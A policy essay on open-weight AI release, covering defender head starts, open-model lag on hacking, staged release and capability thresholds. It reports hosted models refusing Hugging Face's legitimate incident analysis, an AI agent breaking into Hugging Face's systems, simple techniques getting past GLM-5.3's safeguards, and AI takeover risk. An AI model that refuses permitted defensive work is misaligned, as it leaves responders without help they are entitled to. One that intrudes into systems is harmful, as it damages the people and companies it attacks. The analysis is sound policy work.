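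The result also depends heavily on the safeguards, which the main example assumes deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. If they deter less than about 42% and the other numbers stay the same, controlled access is better than immediate safeguarded release under Commey's formulas. If they deter less than about 18%, it is better than even a two-year window.

### What AGI would change

People who expect AGI soon and people who doubt it would choose different values for several of the thirteen inputs in Commey's paper. The date of AGI isn't itself an input, and the paper doesn't depend on a forecast.

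The most important number is the permanent loss. Commey sets it at 0.38 for safeguarded release and never tests a value above 0.90. In the main example, controlled access overtakes immediate safeguarded release when the loss reaches about 0.73. It overtakes a two-year window at about 1.17, which is as much as four and a half years of the extra benefits that safeguarded release has over controlled access. A believer who sees even a small chance that a published model would contribute to an AI takeover would probably put the loss well above 1.17, outside the ranges Commey tests. A sceptic might think 0.38 is too high.

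The model also discounts the future at 35% a year, so a permanent loss counts half as much if it comes two years later. A window therefore looks good partly because it postpones the loss. Discounting at this rate seems reasonable for ordinary business costs, but most people who fear a takeover would not think it half as bad if it happened in 2030 instead of 2028.

Faster AI progress would also change the rates, which Commey holds constant. If both defenders and adversaries became twice as fast, a six-month window would be as good as a year is now, and the chance of success would rise from 60% to 70%. But installing fixes depends on hospitals and water companies, which can't speed up as easily as adversaries. If the adversaries alone became twice as fast, the chance would fall to 51%. Holding the rates constant also leaves out the possibility of a sudden advance that gives every adversary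 a substitute at once, which is close to what some believers expect.

### How far behind open models are

The time that open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is the best available clue to how soon attackers can find a substitute for a withheld model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

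The researchers gave the models 70 short tasks that tested skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of a closed model from February 2026.

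These measurements cover only hacking, not biology. AISI considers the network simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. The researchers did not try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. They also cautioned that open models might not match the large jump in ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

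Later results are mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the best American models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has grown since July.

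The closed models have moved ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two new OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, broke into it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Nobody will know how long this lead lasts until an open model can do the same.

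Hacking is typical in this respect. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models trail closed ones in general ability by an average of four months, up slightly from three in October 2025.

If the lag is put straight into the formula as the time adversaries need, the result is almost as sensitive to the assumption of a constant rate as to the rate itself. If open models were adversaries' only route, and arrived after a random delay averaging five months, the chance that a six-month window works would fall from 60% to 47%. But if they always arrived after exactly five months, defenders would have five clear months, and the chance would be 65%.

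Commey warns that the lag is not the same as an adversary's waiting time. A state that steals the weights doesn't have to wait for an open model, while a small criminal group may have to wait longer because it needs hardware as well as a download. Moonshot, for example, recommends running its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 specialised chips, which also puts the model out of reach of many defenders. No one has yet measured how long either group takes.

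### Two head starts in 2026

Anthropic gave defenders an unusually large head start with Mythos Preview by limiting the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic did not promise to publish the weights afterwards, so this was not a defender-first window in Commey's full sense. The head start ended within five months, when another developer, Z.ai, published GLM-5.3, a comparable model that can also build complete cyberattacks on its own.

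Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights too, but for only two weeks. It said it needed the time to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners took part in the evaluation before Z.ai published the weights. Two weeks may be enough to find serious faults in a model, but a two-week head start for defenders would work only about 9% of the time with the rates in Commey's main example.

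Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai defended the release by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few companies controlling them. Commey's model supports part of this argument. In its main example, a selected group has less than half the defensive reach of an open release, because outsiders look after software and systems that the group doesn't know or care about.

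But the release also gave the tools to opportunists. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They don't say what share of would-be attackers the safeguards put off, which is an input to Commey's model, but their result makes 62% look optimistic for GLM-5.3. They also acknowledge that defenders can benefit from it. Both companies' positions suit their businesses. Anthropic sells hosted access and competes with Z.ai, while Z.ai gains users when people adopt its open models. Commey points out that a company's profits can lead it to withhold too much or publish too much, so neither company's decision shows what is best for everyone else.

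Finding 10,000 vulnerabilities also doesn't protect users until they receive the fixes. Once a developer publishes a fix in open-source code, attackers can study it to discover the flaw and exploit it before users get the update. Ament, Edelman, Barry and four colleagues (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 on Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. The model worked backward from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and produced attacks on six recent Firefox releases. Loading a web page could have let an attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords. One such attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

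Systems that get updates less often than Firefox are even more exposed. To work, a head start has to last until the last important user installs the fix. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to the organisations that need to act. That could speed up the deployment of fixes, but as Commey notes, the announcement included no figures on how quickly vulnerabilities get fixed.

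### When hosted models refuse to help

Access to a hosted model isn't always enough for a defender. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The security team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the intruder had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried leading hosted models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands and the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

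The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the records left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for attacks by having a model ready that they can run themselves.

The case shows that safeguards can hinder defenders, who might not discover the problem until an emergency. But it is only one incident, at a company whose business depends on open models, and Hugging Face wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It also doesn't show that developers should publish their strongest models at once, since GLM-5.2 was sufficient despite being months behind the best ones. Commey suggests two alternatives: giving important defenders a private copy to run themselves, or having the hosting company offer an emergency mode for responders it has already identified.

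OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to an unreleased research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards, so withholding the weights had not kept the model contained.

### Adaptation buffers

Defenders can do a great deal without having the dangerous model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before a foreseeable capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should use it to strengthen their defences.

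Her argument rests on a distinction between the most advanced models and a fixed level of ability. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, so a government can keep track of the few companies able to do it. But once someone has built a model with a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end laptop only a couple of years later. To permanently stop that ability from spreading, a government would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, so that the government eventually had to suspect anyone with a large garden.

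Toner accepts that terrorists could use AI to cause catastrophes, and she criticises supporters of open models who say only that limits won't work. She suggests using the buffer, for example, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, and help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. She offers these ideas as a sketch and says she isn't an expert in security or biodefence.

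She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access to an ability, and she supports the existing practice of keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before equivalent open models appear. Researchers can also get better at predicting which dangerous abilities are coming, so that preparation starts sooner. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because companies could see that ability approaching.

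This kind of buffer can be much longer than a defender-first window, because it starts when there is a warning rather than when a model is finished. A sceptic can support vaccines and better security for their own sake, and loses only some months of access to the newest open models.

Toner's argument offers less to someone who expects AGI soon. She says that if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and the possible loss of control of superintelligent AI, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to misuse. People have often adapted to criminals having new weapons, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Giving a hospital time to update its software may make that hospital harder for an AI pursuing its own goals to break into, but it does not otherwise stop the AI.

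Defenders may also need far more time than they get. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, and for hacking the gap is about half a year. That is plenty of time to update a browser, but not enough to replace a power grid's control systems or develop a universal flu vaccine.

### Publishing only once defences are ready

A developer could instead wait until the defences are ready, however long that takes. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum post written when Llama 2 was a leading open model, proposes a rule modelled on the practice of security researchers, who tell the affected companies about a software flaw, allow a reasonable time for a fix, and then publish. When Google found a practical attack on SHA-1, a widely used method for checking that data has not changed, it gave people 90 days to stop using it.

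Under the proposed rule, evaluators would first look for serious new harms that a model could enable if anyone could download and alter it. They could fine-tune it and combine it with other tools, including the best hosted models. The developer would disclose the findings and work with others on defences. If the model were good at writing fraudulent emails, for example, someone would have to provide a free and reliable filter. The developer could publish the weights once society could withstand everyone having them. A model that enabled no serious new harm could be released immediately.

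The rule could suit people with very different beliefs about how soon AGI will come. If dangerous abilities are slow to arrive, as sceptics expect, it amounts to testing models and then publishing them. It becomes a ban on publishing if believers are right that models will soon have abilities nobody can defend against.

But it sets no deadline, and some threats have no quick defence. If a model could help design a new pathogen and an adequate defence took ten years, the developer would have to wait ten years. The post accepts this, and says that a model with a catastrophic ability and no possible remedy should never go public. A sceptic may find that fair for a proven danger, but has more reason to worry about how evaluators would interpret "serious new harms". One commenter argued that nobody could rule out every harm from a model that people can alter and combine with other tools, so the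 rule would ban even models that are far behind the best.

If officials set a deadline, such as four years to prepare for engineered pandemics, the developer would plan its business around that date, and when it came, everyone would be under pressure to declare an unfinished defence good enough. Without a deadline, the companies and agencies that have to prepare can take as long as they like while the developer bears the cost. The post suggests fining companies that neglect the work, but it doesn't specify who would decide that society was ready.

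Its author endorsed the proposal only about 50%, mainly because evaluators might miss something. Millions of users will try things that a small team did not, and circumstances can change after release. A published model may be harmless alongside today's best hosted model but dangerous when someone combines it with next year's. This is a serious weakness for a believer, who expects next year's model to be much more capable, because defences that were adequate at publication might soon be inadequate.

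## Staged release, from hosted access to download

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps and decides before each one whether to continue. This appeals to people who disagree about how soon AGI will come, because they can agree on the next step without agreeing on the final one. The developer can reverse most steps, but not the release of weights for download, so a good plan requires most of its evidence just before that step.

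### Five steps, and where recall ends

Few developers take all five steps below. The last column is a proposal, not a description of what companies do.

| Step | What people learn | What the developer can still undo | What it should show before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | What the model can do, and how it behaves on real work | Nearly all access, unless someone steals the weights | Results of tests for dangerous abilities |
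| Vetted testers | Faults and dangerous uses that its own staff missed | The testers' access | Fixes for serious faults, and monitoring that works |
| Hosted access | What large numbers of people try to do with the model | Anyone's access, and the model's behaviour | That the model would be acceptable without its safeguards |
| Weights for selected holders | How far skilled people can change the model | The holders' permission, but not their copies | That the holders failed to make it dangerous, and that defenders are ready |
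| Public weights | What everyone does with it, as far as anyone can see | Nothing | |

Withdrawing access to a model doesn't undo what it has already done. The OpenAI research model that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was still at the first step of staged release.

From the fourth step on, other people hold copies of the weights, and the developer can no longer recall them. In February 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could still cancel a researcher's permission, but that would not get the copies back.

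A leak becomes more likely as more outsiders hold the weights. If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 10 holders and 63% with 100. A developer that gives weights to a hundred outsiders should assume that they will eventually become public, at a time it can't predict.

Researchers can do some of the same work in a sandbox, where they experiment with the model on machines that someone else controls and never receive the weights. Whoever controls the machines can still withdraw the model, so it makes sense to try a sandbox before releasing copies.

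The absence of serious misuse under hosted access is also only weak evidence for publishing a model, because the developer's monitoring may have prevented it. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and stop state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and said this would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. If a hosted model is misused, however, that is a strong reason not to publish it.

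### GPT-2, GPT-3 and same-day releases

OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version when it announced the model in February, followed by larger versions and then the full model in November. It had worried that people would misuse GPT-2, for example to write phishing emails. OpenAI says it became confident enough to publish the full weights when it "did not observe significant misuse effects".

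Staging by size can show what people do with a weaker model's weights when they are free to use them however they like, which a hosted service can't show. But OpenAI couldn't see how people used the copies they had downloaded. People may also have ignored the small versions because they were too weak to be worth misusing. The decision looks right in hindsight, though the evidence for it was thin.

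With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead offered only hosted access, partly to earn money for its research and partly because it could respond to misuse more easily. It spoke of broadening access over time, but it never published the weights. Its next open-weight language models, gpt-oss, came out in August 2025, almost six years after the full GPT-2. OpenAI hadn't promised to publish GPT-3, but a sceptic can still reasonably take this as a warning that a company has little reason to end a hosted stage that makes money.

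Other developers have published weights on the day they announced a model, as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A same-day release can still follow a long private stage. The Centre for Future Generations noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had delayed its open model because of safety concerns. OpenAI also tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss by altering it. But with a same-day release, the public has no chance to use the model while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

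### What eleven days could reveal about Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised the weights by that date and said it was working with hosting partners and open-source software maintainers to make the rollout reliable. It named no safety condition. Before the release, the Hugging Face page for the weights, *Kimi-K3* (2026), had a countdown clock.

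The eleven days seem to have served their stated purpose. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (vLLM, 2026) reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, could run K3 efficiently on the day the weights came out.

They were also long enough for a first outside test. UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. Besides attacking a simulated company network, K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which in June was the best open model at hacking. But K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

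The first result is a reason to publish K3, since it was well behind models already available, though those models had stronger safeguards. The second is a reason to judge K3 as if it had no safeguards, even before anyone fine-tuned it.

The assessment covered only hacking, and the estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rested on a single set of tasks. Moonshot's hosting of the model also limited which tests the two institutes ran. More thorough assessments take longer. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the weights came out. According to Fasano and colleagues, it published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the model's weights came out and 34 days after the model was announced. A hosted stage would probably need to last at least three to five weeks for even one government body to finish an assessment.

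A developer can learn even less about misuse in 11 days. Suppose a serious kind of misuse would come to light on a hosted service once every 90 days on average. The chance of seeing it within 11 days would be 1 − e^(−11/90), or about 12%, compared with 95% over GPT-2's 264 days. Anyone planning serious misuse of K3 also had a good reason to wait until 27 July, when Moonshot would no longer be able to see what they were doing.

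The hosted stage also reached fewer people than it could have. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions after three days because it had run out of computing capacity, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports. A company in that position has a commercial reason to publish the weights on time, because other companies can then run the model on their own computers.

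### What a need for 64 chips keeps out

Very few people have the 64 specialised chips that Moonshot recommends for running K3, so publishing its weights might look more like giving them to selected holders than to everyone.

But the recommendation is about efficiency. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the size of the weights as 1.56 terabytes, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists settings for groups of eight and 16 chips. If a chip rents for $4 an hour, 16 cost $64 an hour. That would discourage a bored teenager, but not a criminal group that expects to steal millions.

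The teenager may not need any chips, since other companies can host a published model and some may do little to check their users. Hosting still allows some control. Tse and colleagues see the platforms that distribute and host open models as the main places left for checking users and monitoring what they do. A model that needs a rack of expensive hardware will have fewer hosts than one that runs on a laptop, so governments could watch those hosts more easily.

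So far, the rules for hosts are weak. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, the GLM-5.3 licence requires a security review only for organisations with yearly revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. Criminals would probably choose a smaller host, which would not need a review.

The hardware barrier also didn't last. GLM-5.3's weights came out 32 days after K3's, and the two models tied for first among open models on a widely used index of general ability. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as K3. If someone had approved K3's release because it was too big to misuse, its size would have given about a month of protection.

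### Two tiered designs

In *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models would stay fully open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly help science, only credentialed researchers could download it, through an application process like the one for the genetic and health records in UK Biobank. Others could use it in a sandbox. Some future models might be too dangerous for any tier, and the Centre accepts that most of the world would then go without them.

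Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The report suggests that developers make a safety case, meaning a specific claim that a model is safe, evidence for it, and an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. It also allows the tiers to change. For instance, better ways of tracing published models might let developers release more capable ones.

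The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse and colleagues published in 2026, sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights, with documentation and whatever monitoring is possible afterwards. The risk has to be broadly acceptable even for versions that someone has stripped of safeguards or fine-tuned to do harm.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra measures by the developer and the hosting platforms. The developer can release the model in stages, limit it to vetted researchers or particular uses, or host it while deciding about the weights.
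- **Red:** the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the framework can only look to defences elsewhere, because nobody can recall it.

A model's zone depends on who might misuse it, what it can do after skilled people have modified it, where people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. If defences improve, a model that is yellow this year could be green in two years. Tse and colleagues also want developers to retest a model whenever the form of release changes. That rule suits staged release, because a developer moving from hosted access to download could not rely on tests of the hosted version.

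Sceptics would probably prefer the zones, because green clearly permits publication and a yellow or red model can move back toward green. But the framework relies on an overall judgement, without numbers, and leaves much of that judgement to developers. One developer, Z.AI, helped write the framework. Believers would probably prefer *Beyond the binary*, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish and gives outside institutes a larger role. Its weakness for them is that credentialed researchers would get copies of models that have already exceeded a safety threshold, and one leak would make such a model public.

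The yellow zone has a gap too. It allows staged release, which normally ends with public weights, but doesn't require a model to become green before the last stage. A developer could complete every stage without the risk falling.

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of choosing a release channel, because Z.ai widened hosted access between the security partners' tests and the release of the weights. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, the other organisation behind the framework, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights. Tse and colleagues don't say which zone the model was in. The weak safeguards that Fasano and colleagues later found mattered a lot if it was yellow, but should not have mattered if it was green, because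 a green model has to be acceptable without any safeguards.

### What sceptics and believers would fear

A sceptic might accept a few weeks of hosted access and still worry that the stage will never end. Neither design has a time limit, so a developer whose model is stuck in the yellow zone or in a sandbox has no deadline by which someone must give it an answer.

Sceptics also fear that staging would leave open models further behind closed ones, which they now trail by about four months on average. If every open model first spent six months in hosted access, the gap would be about ten months. It could grow further because developers build on each other's models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines trained its open model, Inkling, partly on data generated by other open models, including one of Moonshot's.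 If each generation had to wait for the previous one's weights, every generation would add another six months to the gap. The real effect is probably much smaller, since developers can also get data from hosted models if the terms allow it.

In 2024, OpenAI suggested a cost threshold that would ease some of these worries. It argued that developers should assess catastrophic risks for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but not for much cheaper ones, where the assessment could take up a large part of the budget. But cheap models keep getting better, so the threshold would need regular updates.

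People who expect AGI soon worry instead that developers will release models on schedule whatever the tests find. K3 is a good example. Testers from two governments reported that its safeguards did not prevent attempted attacks, and four days later Moonshot released the weights on the promised date. Releasing them may still have been the right decision, given how far K3 trailed the best models. But in its announcement, Moonshot didn't mention any finding that would have changed the date.

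### Stages that end on a date and stages that end on evidence

Setting a date for the end of a stage lets everyone see whether the developer has kept its word, lets hosting companies prepare, and prevents anyone from extending the stage just by doing nothing. But unless someone has the power to move the date, it will stay the same even after bad news.

A stage that ends on evidence can respond to that evidence if the condition for ending it depends on the results. Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights at once but held back those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, which it was still testing, and promised to publish them "once that work is complete" (Willison 2026, *Inkling*). Tse and colleagues say that Z.ai published GLM-5.3 only after completing its safety evaluations. But a company can complete an evaluation whatever it finds. A real condition would specify which results would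 lead the company to publish and which would stop it.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* favors staged releases because weights can't be recalled once they are published, so at least one company that publishes weights accepts the case for staging.

Even with a good condition, the evaluators may not have an answer when the stage is due to end. The default then applies, and the invented release decision shows how much it matters to each side. After a wait, publishing is worth 8 in the slow future and −60 in the fast one, and holding is worth 0. Suppose the evaluators finish on time in 70% of cases and are always right when they do, so the default applies in the other 30%.

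| Default if there is no answer | Slow future | Fast future | Sceptic expects (p = 1%) | Believer expects (p = 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 8 | −18 | 7.7 | −7.6 |
| Hold | 5.6 | 0 | 5.5 | 2.2 |

The sceptic expects to lose 2.2 if the default is to hold, and the believer expects to lose 9.8 if the default is to publish. Holding is the minimax-regret choice between these two defaults, because its largest regret is 2.4, compared with 18 for publishing. As before, this conclusion depends on the −60.

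Both losses shrink as the evaluators get faster. If only 5% of evaluations went unfinished, the sceptic would lose 0.4 and the believer 1.6. Funding for testing would then do more to resolve the disagreement than further argument about the default.

The default also affects how hard developers and evaluators try to finish the evaluation. If the weights are released automatically at the deadline, a developer gains by giving evaluators poor access and waiting. Withholding the weights by default gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate, but it also lets an overcautious agency block a release by never reaching a conclusion, and each missed deadline will remind sceptics of that risk.

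A workable compromise is to set dates for the steps that a developer can reverse, but to require evaluation results before it releases the weights, because it can't take them back. Hosted access could begin on a fixed day unless testers had found a serious fault. If the evaluators had no result by the deadline for the weights, the developer would by default widen access in some reversible way, for example by admitting many more researchers to a sandbox, and the evaluators would have to publish what was still missing. They could extend the stage once, for a fixed period, and then a named official would have to decide whether to release the weights and give reasons. The deadline would be paused if the developer refused the evaluators access.

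Under this arrangement, people who doubt that AGI is near would have to wait some months for the weights, but nobody could turn the delay into a ban by staying silent. Those who expect AGI soon would know that the weights could not be released just because a set date had passed, though an official under pressure might still approve the release on weak evidence.

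## Capability thresholds that sceptics and believers could both accept

An official who has to approve or block a release needs to know beforehand which findings should block it. One way to settle this is to set a capability threshold, which specifies an ability and the measures that must follow once a model has it. Developers usually write thresholds as if-then commitments, such as "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute.

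### How an if-then commitment works

A commitment of this kind has four parts: a dangerous ability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire; tests for whether a model is close to having it; the safeguards the model would then need; and a promise to delay the model, or stop developing it, if the safeguards aren't ready.

His main example of a tripwire is the ability to coach someone through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests that a model would cross it if its coaching gave a college-educated person with no relevant expertise more than a 10% chance of success, given perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting this advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't deploy the model or even keep it.

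Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone build and use a weapon, because the test would involve making and releasing one. Testers mostly use easier tasks, such as questions about biology, and assume that a model that fails these would also fail as a weapons adviser. But a model may do better with prompts, training or tools that the testers didn't try. Karnofsky therefore suggests applying the safeguards when tests show that a model is getting near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

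Taken literally, the example rules out publishing such a model, since terrorists can download weights as easily as anyone else. Karnofsky sees a case for saying so outright, but he leaves the question open because open models have especially large benefits. He thinks some risks might justify tighter security and restrictions on a hosted model without justifying the loss of open weights. That is a reason to set the risk threshold for withholding weights higher than the one for safeguarding hosted models, but the fact that nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model is a reason to set it lower.

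### Six candidate abilities

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives five criteria for choosing tripwires. The ability should pose a plausible new danger and might arrive fairly soon. Its description should be precise enough to guide testers. The safeguards should be hard to build, because otherwise nobody needs to promise them in advance. And without safeguards there should be a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He proposes six abilities:

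- advising a non-expert well enough to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources to develop such weapons as well as a team of top experts could in 2023
- making professional persuasion far cheaper for each person persuaded
- raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
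- doing the work of a leading company's AI researchers at similar cost, or otherwise making AI progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024

Only the last of the six tripwires has much to do with AGI, so a sceptic could accept the other five without accepting anyone's forecast. But they are not equally good reasons to withhold weights. Karnofsky thinks the case for the two hacking tripwires is probably weaker, because defenders could use the same abilities. He says the best response to a persuasive model might sometimes be to let everyone use it, so that people willing to break the rules gain no advantage. Crossing that tripwire might even be a reason to publish a model's weights.

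### What the promise costs each side

Karnofsky presents the commitment as a compromise that works much like an adaptive pathway, with believers expecting it to require important safeguards soon and sceptics expecting it to require little more than the tests.

The higher the test's false-alarm rate, the more a sceptic gives up by making the promise. In the invented release decision, publishing is worth 10 in the slow future, so a test that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless models reduces that value by 0.2 on average, and one that blocks 30% reduces it by 3. A sceptic who gives the fast future a 1% chance also gains from the test. With the earlier miss rate of 13%, it prevents about 52 of the 60 units of harm in that future, for an expected gain of 0.52.

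| False-alarm rate | Cost in the slow future | Sceptic (p = 1%), compared with publishing at once | Believer (p = 60%), compared with publishing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | +0.3 | +31.1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | about 0 | +31.0 |
| 20% | 2 | −1.5 | +30.4 |
| 30% | 3 | −2.4 | +30.0 |

Even this sceptic would choose the threshold over immediate release if the false-alarm rate were below about 5%. False alarms matter little to the believer, who could therefore agree to reduce them and lose almost nothing, provided the test still caught as many dangerous models.

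The table treats false alarms as independent, but a threshold that is too low can block every model after a certain point. Suppose a developer would otherwise publish ten models, each a little more capable than the last. If a test wrongly blocks 2% of models at random, the public loses a fifth of one model on average. If the threshold is too low and the fourth model crosses it, every later model will cross it too, and the public loses seven. This could happen even with a perfectly accurate test, because the mistake would be in thinking that the ability was dangerous.

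### Scores that both sides expect to be high

Test scores are the easiest trigger to use, but probably the worst one for this bargain. In a joint essay in Asterisk, *AI 2027* agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI might saturate all the capability benchmarks in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 by 2027 or 2028. Saturating a benchmark means matching or beating human experts on everything in it.

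Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about what high benchmark scores would show. They think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. A model could fix the software faults in SWE-Bench, a well-known programming test, better than any engineer and still be unable to replace one. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and real work but considers it smaller. It treats some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as important evidence of how close companies are to automating that research.

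If the threshold were an expert-level score, models would probably cross it soon, as both sides predicted, so neither would have a reason to change its mind. Believers would want the weights withheld, and sceptics would object that the threshold had measured the wrong thing. Sceptics who had agreed to the threshold because they expected to give up little would then lose access to the weights of every new model.

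Sceptics and believers can agree more easily about what low scores show. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing viruses, both can accept that it won't be good at advising someone on biological weapons.

### Triggers both sides would read alike

| Trigger | When both sides would probably read it alike | Main weakness as a rule for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | When scores are low | High scores will soon be normal |
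| Trials with novices | When both sides have approved the task beforehand | Slow, expensive, and limited to harmless substitutes |
| Real incidents | When investigators can show what the model contributed | The first one may come after publication |
| Speed-up of AI research | When it is very large | It describes a company's progress, not one model's danger |

In a trial with novices, one group gets the model, textbooks and search engines, and a control group gets only the textbooks and search engines. Both attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps in making a weapon but are safe, for instance because they use a pathogen that can't spread between people. Karnofsky calls the most demanding tests of this kind "limit evals". If a model does well on them, testers have no harder practical test left, and he thinks people should then assume it may well have the dangerous ability.

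A person's views on AGI should make little difference to how they interpret such a trial. Sceptics could still object that terrorists work in worse conditions than laboratory volunteers, and believers could object that terrorists are more determined. Both could raise these objections before the trial, when they don't yet know which side the result will favour.

Karnofsky also describes a version that needs no dangerous model, in which a human expert plays the AI and advises novices by text chat. If the novices did no better than the control group, everyone would have less reason to worry about AI advisers. If they did much better, testers could see which steps the advice helped with most and use the transcripts to write quicker tests. Believers and sceptics could run this experiment before arguing about where to put the threshold.

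Incidents are more convincing than trials, but for some dangers they come too late. Karnofsky expects that early cases of AI-assisted fraud would prompt banks to improve their defences before losses became enormous, so fraud doesn't need a tripwire. But the first engineered pandemic could be a catastrophe. Incidents are most useful when they involve a hosted model whose weights the developer hasn't yet published.

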